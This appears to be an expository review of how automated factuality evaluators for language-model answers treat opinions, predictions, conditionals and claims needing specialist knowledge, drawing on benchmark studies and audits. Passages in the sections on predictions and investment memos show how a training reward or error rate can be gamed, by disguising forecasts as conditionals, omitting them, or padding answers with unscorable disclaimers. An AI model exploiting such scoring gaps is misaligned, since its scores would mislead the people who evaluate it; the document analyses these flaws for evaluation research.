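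Attribution also limits what a verdict means. The claim that Rose praised Boseman is true if Rose did so, whatever Boseman achieved. The same applies to reported facts. An answer might say that a certain guidebook names Thomas Telford as the designer of the Forth Bridge. If the guidebook does, the claim is marked correct even though it repeats an error. An evaluator therefore needs to check both the report and its content when the content is factual. Attributions such as "many people consider" are harder to check because they name nobody whose views a search could find.

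Sometimes the text being evaluated reports other people's opinions. *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) evaluates summaries of opinion pieces, such as product reviews, by comparing the claims in a summary with the claims in the original reviews. If a summary says that buyers find a kettle noisy, the reviews are the right knowledge source, and the kettle's actual noise level doesn't need to be measured.

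### Evaluative words that evidence can test

In the graphics card example from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, one card has a memory bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second, about 24% more than the other's 360. One version of the example answer calls the difference "relatively small" and adds that it "may not be noticeable in real-world applications". This remark suggests a standard for "relatively small" that tests with real programs could check. But the sample rewrite in VERIFY's prompt omits the remark, so the judge has to decide whether the difference is small without that standard.

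Other evaluative words are clear enough that evidence can refute claims that use them. PerplexityAI wrote that an actress had appeared in several successful films, including *Zero* (2018), which Wikipedia describes as a commercial failure. Min and colleagues classified this claim as contradicted rather than subjective. A filter that excluded it as subjective would have missed the error.

### What splitting does to a judgement

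Splitting a sentence that mixes fact and judgement should separate the two. How the sentence is split can also affect the score, as with SAFE's four claims about Longwood House, which Song and colleagues criticise for overlapping. Two of the claims state facts (that it is a place and that it is a museum), and two express nearly the same opinion, that it is one of the best.

If the judge supports the two factual claims and leaves the opinions unsettled, the strict score is 50%. It would be 33% without the trivial claim that Longwood House is a place. If a filter removes both opinions, the score rises to 100%, but a reader who already knew that Longwood House was a museum would learn nothing from the remaining two claims.

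Splitting can also turn a checkable statement into an opinion. For example, the claim that a particular travel guide ranks Longwood House among the best museums of its kind can be checked against the guide. If the extraction step drops the guide and keeps the ranking, only an opinion remains. The filter may then discard it, and the answer loses credit for a correct statement.

### The case for leaving opinions out

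Song and colleagues argue that checking unverifiable content can penalise models unfairly. Training a model on the resulting score also discourages it from making judgements, even when a user asks for them.

FactBench may be an example of this penalty. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, one with 70 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and one with 405 billion. Researchers usually expect the larger version of a model to be more accurate, but here it scored about the same or worse. The table shows the larger model's score minus the smaller model's, in percentage points, for each evaluator and each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

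| Evaluator | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | −1.5 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| SAFE | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| FActScore | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Factcheck-GPT | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

VERIFY found evidence against a smaller share of the larger model's statements than of the smaller model's, but left a larger share undecidable. To find out why, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the 30 cases with the largest gaps between the two models. They noticed the larger model used more subjective words, such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". A classifier trained to recognise opinionated text labelled 9.4% of the larger model's statements as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller model's.

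In one case, both models recommended the same Debian guidebook. The smaller model called it a guidebook of Debian basics, and VERIFY marked this statement as supported. The larger model called it "a solid foundation" for understanding them. VERIFY marked that statement undecidable because the search had found a comment that the book was a nice way to get started but lacked in-depth information. The larger model lost credit for the value judgement in "solid" rather than for an error about the book's contents.

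The comparison between evaluators fits this explanation. Factcheck-GPT uses its language model's own knowledge when a search finds nothing, so it is less likely to leave a statement undecided, and it scores the larger model slightly higher on two of the three levels. But subjectivity probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if every additional subjective statement became undecidable, the larger model would lose only about 1.9 points, less than the 2.7-point gap on easy prompts. The 30 cases are also weaker evidence than a random sample would be, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose them for their large gaps.

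### The case against leaving them out

The Debian example also supports the opposite view. Someone choosing a book wants to know whether it is good, and a reviewer's complaint that it lacks depth is relevant evidence. An evaluator that ignores the word "solid" checks only that the book exists and covers the subject, which the person asking may already know.

A false factual claim can also look like an opinion. VERIFY's labelling prompt includes a description of a Chinese pharmaceutical company founded in 2018. A few sentences later, the description credits the company with "a long history of success". The word "long" is vague, but few people would apply it to a company that young. The prompt labels the statement a *Claim*, so VERIFY would check it, whereas a filter that drops viewpoints would discard it unchecked.

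Professional fact-checkers rate many claims that are phrased as opinions. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had already rated, keeping only those whose text gave enough information to judge whether they were true. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 60% of them as expressing an opinion, meaning a personal belief, evaluation or subjective interpretation, and 40% as stating a fact. Saju and colleagues reviewed 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 48. A filter that removed the claims labelled as opinions would have discarded about 37,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated.

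These claims come from public debate, and fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so the 60% figure does not carry over to chatbot answers. It does show that a claim's wording is a poor guide to whether evidence can settle it. Saju and colleagues also asked five language models to judge the claims, and all five made more mistakes on factual-sounding claims than on claims phrased as opinions. This does not support the idea that opinion-like claims are too hard for models to judge.

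### Recognising an opinion

Researchers also disagree about what "subjective" means. A prompt in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) defines objective statements as those that evidence can prove true or false, and subjective ones as those that depend on viewpoint, taste or interpretation. This definition is close to the one required to filter for verifiable claims.

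CheckThat!, a yearly competition in automated fact-checking, used another definition in 2025 for a task that involved sorting sentences from news articles into subjective and objective. The criteria in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) concern whether the article's author expresses a view. A sentence that contains only reported speech is objective, whatever the speaker said. Some statements of the author's own beliefs or feelings also count as objective. An intensifier, as in "so damaged", can make a sentence subjective. A classifier that applied these criteria perfectly would still be a poor filter for verifiable claims, because it would keep some beliefs and feelings that nobody can check and could reject a checkable report of damage because of the word "so".

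Sorting text sentence by sentence also removes context. *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes the lack of the surrounding article as a key difficulty of the task. The problem is worse when factuality evaluators apply a classifier to atomic claims, which are often shorter than sentences and have lost more of their context. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did this, so their figures of 9.4% and 7.5% are better read as a comparison between two models than as the true share of opinions in either model's output. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists no subjectivity task this year. Its tasks are finding sources, checking numerical and temporal claims, and writing fact-checking articles.

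A scale can describe partly subjective text better than two labels can. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) uses scores from 0 (very objective) to 100 (very subjective). Human annotators gave varied scores to the same texts. In a trial on eight texts, the scores from several language models differed from the human scores by 1 to 18 points. An 18-point difference could easily move a text near the middle of the scale across a filter's cut-off, though it hardly matters for a text near either end.

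Some of this disagreement is avoidable. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) adopts a framework with three sources of disagreement between annotators:

- **The task is ambiguous.** In a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", annotators may label Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines tell them which to choose.
- **The text lacks context.** Whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it.
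- **The annotators differ.** Their backgrounds, experience and emotional state can lead them to different judgements, all of them valid.

Better guidelines would settle whether to count "leading company" as a fact, and more context might settle whether a difference in bandwidth is small, but neither would make people agree on which bridge is the most beautiful. If annotators still disagree with clear instructions and the full context, their disagreement is reasonable evidence that the statement is a bare opinion.

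### Judgements in investment memos

Investment research is a hard case for both sides, because readers want a judgement and the facts behind it are public. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official documents such as quarterly filings. They extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. They required the agents to end each memo with an overall assessment that was constructive, mixed or cautious in tone.

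In an example memo about the home improvement retailer Home Depot, the agent Codex took a "constructive" view. Luo and colleagues labelled this *not applicable*, their category for content that can't be directly fact-checked, and did not count it as an error, reasoning that an interpretive judgement has no single factual value to check. This is fair to the agent, since no filing states whether a quarter was constructive. But the memo opens with this view and repeats it in the conclusion, so its main message goes unchecked.

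The view also depends on claims that the evaluators did check. Of the memo's 47 claims, they refuted seven. Several of those said that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although its earnings release reported an increase of 0.8%. According to the memo itself, this figure matters because it separates the growth of the existing business from the effect of acquisitions. The agent therefore reached its view without a figure that it considered important. That doesn't make the view wrong, since a small increase would if anything support it. An evaluator that refuted every judgement with an error among its grounds would be too harsh. (The example is also unusually bad. Only 25 of Codex's 360 memos had six or more refuted claims.)

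The *not applicable* label covers more than judgements. Of the eleven claims in the Home Depot memo that received it, about half concern the memo's sources and limits. One says that the source files disclose sales, profit and several other figures. Anyone can check this by opening the files, and the evaluators did check the claims of non-disclosure, which they refuted.

The judgements do not count as errors, but they still affect the error rate. Luo and colleagues divide the number of refuted claims by the number of all extracted claims, including those labelled *not applicable*, so an agent can lower its error rate by adding interpretations and disclaimers. That label covers 19.1% of Codex's claims but only 8.4% to 10.6% of the other agents'. Excluding these claims would raise Codex's rate of refuted claims from 1.77% to 2.18%, and that of Claude, another agent, from 1.28% to 1.40%.

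An evaluator could instead check whether the evidence supports the judgement. Luo and colleagues' scheme includes a type of check for whether an interpretation rests on disclosed evidence, but the instructions to the agents do not define the three tones. A definition would make "constructive" at least partly measurable. If it meant that sales and net earnings had both risen, the evidence would support the view of Home Depot, since they rose by 14.1% and 7.0%. If it also required operating cash flow to rise, the 6.4% fall in the memo's table would refute the view.

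## How should predictions be treated?

Unlike an opinion, a prediction usually turns out to be true or false, but no evidence settles it when an evaluator checks the answer. An evaluator that labels both "not verifiable" doesn't record the date when the prediction can be checked.

Professional fact-checkers mostly decline to rate predictions. In *How We Work*, an account of its methods, the fact-checking site Lead Stories rules out predictions and prophecies, along with pure opinions and vague statements. It does accept claims that someone could in theory check with the right evidence or witnesses, even if this is very hard in practice, so it does not exclude predictions merely because evidence is hard to find. Angie Holan, an editor at the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, rejects predictions in *8 tips for fact checking from politifact* because they are not facts. A student fellow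 from RJI, a journalism institute, interviewed Holan and her counterparts at FactCheck.org and the *Washington Post* and reported the same rule.

Fact-checkers can follow this rule because they choose which statements to investigate. An evaluator that scores a whole answer still needs a way to handle the forecasts in it.

### Speculation and conditionals

Some evaluators exclude predictions unless they are conditional. VERIFY has no unit label for predictions, but Liu and Wang print a separate prompt, which they attribute to FactBench, for deciding whether a claim is verifiable. Under this prompt, a claim must concern past or present events, conditions or characteristics. Speculation about the future fails unless the claim itself states a condition, in which case the model can assess whether the result would plausibly follow. One example in the prompt is the claim that the price of gold could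 drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, which counts as verifiable because economic principles can be used to assess it. A plain forecast that gold will be cheaper in a year would fail.

Applying the rule to these two claims gives almost the opposite of the right result. In a year, anyone can check the plain forecast against a price chart. The conditional may never become testable, because demand for gold jewellery may never disappear. Even if demand did collapse and the price rose, that would not disprove the conditional, because the claim is only that the price "could" fall. A judge can find the conditional plausible today, but plausibility is weaker than evidence that it is true.

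The exception works better for other conditionals. Measurements confirm that if water reaches 100 °C at sea level, it boils, and a railway's published terms can confirm that a passenger who travels without a ticket has to pay a penalty. The first sentence describes a physical regularity and the second a rule, and both already hold. They can be checked because there is existing evidence for the link between condition and result, and the word "if" is a poor sign of whether such evidence exists.

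*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats hypothetical conditionals as impossible to evaluate. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, consists of claims from language models' answers to Japanese questions about misleading information on social media. Annotators label hypothetical conditionals *Unevaluable*, as they do value judgements. The guidelines give the example that if a certain incident really did occur, the truth will come to light. The definition also covers generalities that depend on an event, so it would probably include the gold claim, and a strict reader might apply it to the one about boiling water too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise excludes hypotheticals unless the text attributes them to someone.

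A rule based on wording is also easy to satisfy. "The bridge will carry trains in 2100" fails Liu and Wang's prompt, but "If its owners maintain it, the bridge will carry trains in 2100" passes and adds little information. In training, they require a verifiability score (the share of an output's claims that pass) above 0.7. An output with six true facts and four plain predictions scores 0.6 and receives the penalty of −1. Adding an "if" to two of the predictions raises the score to 0.8, and the reward becomes 6 − (10 × 0.6) = 0 even if the judge supports none of the four. Deleting all four would give a reward of 2.4. Training therefore somewhat encourages the model to disguise its predictions, and more strongly encourages it to omit them, but doesn't encourage it to make them more accurate.

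### Taking a forecast apart

Much of a typical forecast is checkable at once. Consider this sentence, in which both the organisation and the figures are invented:

> Passenger numbers on the Forth Bridge line rose by 4% in 2025, and the Lothian Rail Forum forecast in March 2026 that the total for 2027 would exceed the total for 2019.

An evaluator that reads it in October 2026 can split it as follows.

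| Part | What would settle it | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger numbers rose by 4% in 2025. | Statistics for 2024 and 2025 | Yes |
| The Lothian Rail Forum published this forecast in March 2026. | The Forum's report | Yes |
| The total for 2027 will exceed the total for 2019. | Statistics for 2027 | No, not before 2028 |

The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* explicitly treat "X predicts Y" as a verifiable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative. As with reported opinions, this works only if the extraction step keeps the attribution.

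Checking the parts separately can miss a weak argument. Suppose the 2025 total was 85% of the 2019 total. Two more years of the 4% growth mentioned in the sentence would bring it to about 92% in 2027, which falls short of the forecast. The growth figure is therefore correct but insufficient to support the forecast. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the Forum may expect a new service to bring in more passengers.

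Models sometimes answer a question about the future by describing the present. One question in JSFactCheckBench is whether Japan will abolish its ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption from 2024. A model replied that no decision to abolish it had been announced, and the annotators marked this as supported, citing a page that reported a decision to keep the system. The reply can be checked because it is about announcements, and it could have been true when written even if the government had abolished the exemption a month later.

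Niwa and colleagues have a special rule for claims that something has not happened. If none of the collected pages mentions it happening, annotators mark the claim as supported without citing a page. Their example is a claim that Japan's national weather agency has made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. The lack of any mention is fairly good evidence there, since newspapers would report such an announcement. It would be much weaker evidence that a small company has no plans to close a factory.

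### Reference time

The reference time determines whether a statement still concerns the future. For the gift tax claim it was 15 February 2026, when the outcome for 2024 was already known. A model trained on older text may still write that something "will" happen in 2024. The prompt that Liu and Wang use gives no current date and forbids outside sources, so a filter that relies on it could discard such a sentence as speculation years after evidence had shown whether it was true.

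JSFactCheckBench records a reference time for every claim, and Niwa and colleagues accept only evidence available by then. The reference time is the date they collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies a time. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the benchmark's 85 questions can change. The answers to 21 questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has an F1 app, may change within a year. The answers to another 18, many about laws or official standards, are likely to take longer to change. The remaining questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, have stable answers.

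Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as judges, with and without the reference time in the prompt. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information) and equals 1 for a perfect judge. The table shows how much the score changed when the prompt included the reference time. The columns differ in the evidence the judge received.

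| Judge | No evidence | Deciding passage | Long extract from the deciding page | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | −0.026 | −0.007 | +0.013 | +0.063 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | −0.026 | −0.029 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| LLM-jp-4 | −0.011 | −0.011 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | −0.001 | +0.021 | +0.035 | +0.003 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.008 | +0.006 | +0.015 | +0.005 |
| Sonnet 5 | −0.007 | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.002 |

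The change was statistically significant in at least one column for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Qwen3-Swallow and Mistral-Nemo-Ja, and in no column for the other three models. Qwen3-Swallow never improved, so stating the date does not reliably help.

However, this was an easy test, because the stated date matched the date of the evidence. A judge that ignored the date and just read the pages would usually have reached the same verdict. Judging a claim as of 2023 while looking at pages from 2026 would be harder, and an evaluator must do this to decide whether an old forecast was reasonable at the time. JSFactCheckBench cannot test this, because its labels hold for a single date.

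### Excluding predictions or comparing them with other forecasts

The simplest treatment is to exclude predictions from the score, which loses little when a forecast is a passing remark. But if a user asks whether the line will be busier in 2027, the forecast is the answer, and a score that omits it covers only the background. An evaluator that excludes predictions should at least compare their deadlines with the reference time and drop only those whose outcome is still open.

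Evaluators can compare a prediction with published forecasts without waiting for the outcome. If a model predicts that passenger numbers will double by 2027 and every published forecast puts growth below 10%, a reader would want to know about the disagreement. But this comparison measures agreement with forecasters, so a model that correctly predicted something they had missed would score badly. Counting the pages that agree with a prediction doesn't help much, since ten news sites may repeat one organisation's forecast.

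An evaluator with web search may make this comparison by accident if its judge finds a news story about the Forum's forecast and marks the bare prediction *supported*. A separate verdict, such as "matches published forecasts as of October 2026", would avoid the confusion.

### Scoring a forecast when the outcome is known

The remaining option is to store the prediction and score it later. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

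$$\text{penalty}=(p-o)^2$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the line's 2027 total will exceed its 2019 total. The penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

The squared difference rewards honesty about uncertainty. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty for stating *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a true probability of 0.8, stating 0.8 costs 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty costs 0.20 and stating 0.5 costs 0.25. A single result says little about a forecaster, since one in five events with a probability of 0.8 will fail to happen, so an evaluator needs to average over many forecasts.

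A low average penalty can also come from easy questions. A model that gives a 0.99 probability that the bridge will still be standing next year will almost certainly get a penalty of only 0.0001, but the prediction takes no skill. Liu and Wang had a related problem when they trained a model to state its confidence in ordinary claims. As correct claims came to outnumber incorrect ones, the model could keep its penalty low by being confident about everything. They changed the score to give more weight to the rarer group.

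This kind of weighting changes which probability a model should state to get the best score. If 90% of claims are correct, but correct and incorrect claims have equal total weight, a model that cannot tell them apart minimises its penalty by stating 50%, not 90%. For forecasts, it seems safer to keep the ordinary score and compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as predicting that last year's trend will continue.

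These methods require a prediction to have both a probability and a deadline. If a model says that the bridge will eventually close, an evaluator can never mark the prediction as failed. With a deadline but no probability, an evaluator can record whether the prediction came true, but the formula has no value for *p*. Setting *p* to 1 would treat a cautious "probably" as certainty. The claim about trains in 2100 has a deadline but no probability, and its result won't be known for 74 years, too late to help anyone choose between today's models.

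Many corporate promises have the same gaps. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) followed up 1,000 forward-looking claims from documents that 50 companies filed before first selling shares to the public. It sorts claims by how directly later evidence can test them. A promise to launch a product in a named country by a certain quarter is *directly verifiable*. An aim to expand into international markets is *indirectly verifiable* because it sets no precise benchmark. A wish to "revolutionize sustainable living" is *aspirational*. According to the paper's comparison of datasets, ML-Promise, a 2025 collection of promises from companies' sustainability reports, does not use later evidence to determine what happened.

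Annotators compared the claims mainly with later company filings. They could not label a claim *not delivered* before its deadline, or just because they found no evidence of delivery. They judged 36.9% of the claims delivered, 29.6% partially delivered, 3.1% not delivered and 0.7% reversed, and left 29.7% indeterminate. The small share of failures is weak evidence that companies keep their promises, because companies write these filings and have little reason to document a promise they dropped.

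Eight language models then judged the same claims, and their accuracy ranged from 18.1% to 44.1%. Answering "delivered" every time would have scored 36.9%. Some errors were failures to return a valid judgement, which affected a third of the claims for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models also worked from at most eight retrieved passages per claim, which may not have included the evidence the annotators used. Even so, the results suggest that language models cannot yet do the later scoring of such claims without human checks.

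Partial success causes a further problem for the Brier score, which needs an outcome of 1 or 0. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which compares Greek politicians' promises with legislation, has a *deferred* category for laws that leave the promised change to later executive measures, which the government may never issue. If a model gave such a promise a 0.8 probability of being kept, its penalty would be 0.04 if passing the law counts as success, and 0.64 if success requires the change itself and that hasn't happened. The evaluator has to choose between these definitions of success when it stores the forecast, because a choice made after the law passes could be made to suit the result.

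## What happens when checking a claim takes specialist knowledge?

A claim can stay unsettled even when the evidence exists and a search finds relevant pages, as with the claim about the fatigue resistance of the Forth Bridge's steel. A judge that sees a few short passages has to decide without a specialist's knowledge, and it can reject a true claim or accept a false one.

### Why relevant evidence can fail to settle a claim

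Song and colleagues examined 40 claims that VeriScore had marked supported and 40 it had marked unsupported, all taken from GPT-4o's simple explanations and its continuations of recent non-fiction books. The supported claims read like encyclopedia entries, and the search snippets contained the same information in similar words. For the unsupported claims, the snippets left out part of the claim or mentioned its parts without the connection between them. They gave no direct evidence against these claims.

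One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers together with the Meiji era. A page about a stuffed tiger displayed in 1850 would support the claim even if it didn't mention the era, but the judge would have to infer this from the date. The claim about Chuck Norris's "solidified" reputation also requires the judge to infer a link.

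Other claims sum up a large body of evidence, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world, or that a commander named Marshall ensured that a field manoeuvre in the Philippines went flawlessly. A single snippet is unlikely to establish either. Such claims also tend to be longer. In samples of 200, claims from simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies.

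Some claims are true only under conditions they do not state. The steel claim might be true of plain test bars but false of plates with rivet holes. A page reporting either result would be relevant but would not settle the claim as worded. Medical guidance raises the same problem when a threshold applies to one group of patients and the search finds a passage about another.

Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using only the search results. The labelers judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. With so few contradictions, an *unsupported* verdict gives little information about whether the model made something up.

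Even a paper chosen by specialists may not be enough to check a claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* uses 718 claims from databases that experts maintain in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. For 406 of the biology claims, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the database labels 60.3% of the time when given one abstract that experts had linked to the claim, and 52.2% when given five abstracts from an ordinary search. In both cases the model refuted too many claims, partly because it treated a lack of explicit support as refutation.

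### An audit of cardiology claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a judge in a field where written guidelines settle many questions. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines give numerical thresholds and grade each recommendation by strength. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into atomic claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. Masimov and colleagues tried four retrieval methods and ran each three times.

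In the first round of checking, GPT-4.1-mini refuted claims 606 times, and Masimov and colleagues reviewed each refutation by hand. Many were about the same claim in different runs, so the table also counts distinct claims.

| Result of the audit | Refuted verdicts | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the judge was wrong | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
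| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |

By this standard, 49% to 55% of the refuted claims were not true errors, depending on the retrieval method. The rate also depends on how the last two rows are classified. A clinician who wants current advice could reasonably count a claim based on an old guideline as an error, which would raise the overall share of correct refutations from 47% to 53%.

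The audit's only clinician, a practising internist, reviewed the 62 distinct claims provisionally labelled as errors and confirmed 59. The internist did not review all the claims labelled as wrongly refuted by the judge, and some of those labels may be wrong. Masimov and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-5.4 as a second judge, and it also refuted the claim in 113 of the 235 cases with that label. The two models may share a weakness, or the audit may have missed real errors. Even if all 113 were real errors, about a third of the original refutations would still be wrong.

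The internist also reviewed 100 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five incorrect. The sample deliberately included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed in a larger set of 300. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After adjusting for this selection, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are incorrect (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

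This rate is low, but it applies to many claims. Masimov and colleagues project about 450 errors among the 14,274 claims the judge accepted, with a range of 95 to 963. The judge caught 284 errors, so it may well have missed more than it caught, even though nearly all the claims it accepted were correct.

All five errors were close to what the guidelines say. Two answers put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Another misreported a Class IIa recommendation, which doctors should consider, as the stronger Class I. A passage on the right topic can make such claims look supported unless the judge compares every number and qualification.

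The system also rewrote claims that the judge refuted, which turned 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the judge had wrongly refuted into errors. False alarms therefore matter more to a developer who uses a judge to correct answers than to one who only reports a score.

### How other audits compare

Other evaluators also reject claims less reliably than they accept them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two authors independently labelled 300 claims from biographies and answers to general prompts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's *supported* verdicts but only 65% of its *unsupported* ones. The prompts did not require specialist annotators, so the problem is not confined to technical subjects.

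*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) recruited two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to judge 958 claims about 50 concepts using a survey paper and web snippets as evidence. VeriScore matched their judgements on 69% of claims, with a kappa of only 0.27. The annotators agreed with each other most on factuality in the life sciences, where their kappa was 0.57.

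Agreement is usually higher when the judge and the human only need to compare a claim with a particular text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a judge decided whether a quotation supported each of 70 clinical claims, and each pair of raters agreed on 89% to 91% of the claims. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten language models vote on whether a clinical summary contained certain facts. The cohen's kappa between the models' vote and the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81 for one summarising system and 0.75 for another. A single physician's kappa was 0.67 for the first system.

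These results do not mean that the judges can assess medical content. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that detects missing facts may still misjudge whether a treatment is appropriate.

In finance, *FinReasoning* (2026) had two experts review a sample of a judge's assessments. One expert rated 6,345 assessments (about 93%) valid and 495 invalid. The experts had the correct answer and the scoring rules, so the review tested grading against a known answer, which an evaluator checking a new financial claim does not have.

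Seeing the judge's verdict can also affect whether annotators agree with it. To validate their encyclopedia evaluation, Saeed and Razniewski showed a human expert the claim, the evidence and the judge's verdict, and asked whether the expert agreed. Agreement was between 87.9% and 93.9% for *supported* and *insufficient* verdicts, and lower for *refuted*. People may accept a plausible verdict they would not have reached themselves, which is why the cardiology study hid the verdicts in its check of accepted claims.

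Specialist tools can make a judge's rejections more reliable, as in chess commentary. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), four expert annotators reviewed 50 claims with the help of a chess engine, a program that analyses positions. They agreed with 83% to 94% of the judge's *incorrect* verdicts, though the study counted claims that annotators had called "mostly correct" as incorrect, which somewhat inflates the agreement figures. An engine can calculate whether a move loses a piece, but a judge checking a historical claim has to infer the answer from whatever people wrote about it.

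### How reliable are the experts?

Audits usually treat the expert's verdict as the right answer. ExpertQA (Malaviya et al., 2024) was an early such benchmark for specialist subjects. Huang and colleagues cite it as an example of relying on one or two experts per item and treating their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Two experts can agree and both be wrong, especially if they read the same misleading source. When Huang and colleagues had experts review ExpertQA items on which their own checker disagreed with the original label, the experts often sided with the checker. The benchmark did not include the original experts' reasons, so some of these disputes had no clear resolution.

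Huang and colleagues measured experts' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts had to check. The experts were doctoral-level researchers judging long AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, where each had published peer-reviewed work as first author. Huang's team had inserted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier, into 120 of the 143 hidden claims. The other 23 were narrow claims that a cited source supported.

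Without the automated checkers, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by marking every hidden claim unsupported. Even if they judged every true claim correctly, they caught only about half of the inserted errors. They knew their pay depended partly on passing hidden tests, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The reviewers' accuracy rose to 80.4% after their first round of reviewing an automated checker's verdicts and evidence, compared with 72.7% for the checker alone. In that round they corrected 32 mistakes by accepting the checker's verdict and kept 19 correct answers when its verdict was different. They gave up a correct answer for the checker's wrong one four times. In the 16 cases where they and the checker were both wrong, they never found the right answer.

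Two more rounds with stronger checkers brought the specialists to 90.9%. Some of this gain may come from rechecking the same claims, but the result suggests that experts are more useful for comparing evidence than for finding all of it themselves. Building the benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, including work by the research team.

### What improves the check?

The studies tested several remedies and measured different outcomes, so the gains in this table show what each remedy changed but cannot be used to rank the remedies.

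| Remedy | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only the relevant section of a specialist guideline (Masimov and colleagues) | Share of refuted claims that were real errors | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Repeat the whole process three times (Masimov and colleagues) | Share of the 59 known errors found | 36–41% | 71–80% |
| Search more deeply with the same checker (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy on research reports | 69.1% | 68.3% |
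| Read whole documents and ask follow-up questions, instead of using snippets (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy on research reports | 52–59% | 83.4% |
| Extract the relevant facts from papers before judging, instead of using abstracts (*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*) | Agreement with expert databases | 65% | 77% |
| Show experts the checkers' evidence (Huang and colleagues) | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims | 60.8% | 90.9% |

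Restricting the cardiology search to the right guideline and section helped less than one might expect. It raised the number of distinct errors found from 42 to 47 of 59, but half of the refutations were still wrong. The researchers could direct the search to the right section because they had written each question from it, but a real user's question would not identify the section. Checking against a narrower source can also lead to rejecting claims that another authority supports, as happened with 50 of the cardiology verdicts.

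More searching helps only if the checker can use what it finds. In the comparison on research reports, a tool called GPT-Researcher accepted nearly all the supported claims, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, such tools accept a source as support even if it merely discusses the same topic as the claim.

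Snippet-based evaluators made the opposite mistake, with VeriScore accepting only 37% of the supported claims and SAFE 41%. About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have been slightly more accurate than either. Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, did much better using the same model, GPT-4.1. It summarises each document and then searches it for the details needed to judge the claim. However, experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reviewing its earlier verdicts, so the labels may favour it. DeepFact-Eval also costs $1.16 per claim, far more than a snippet check.

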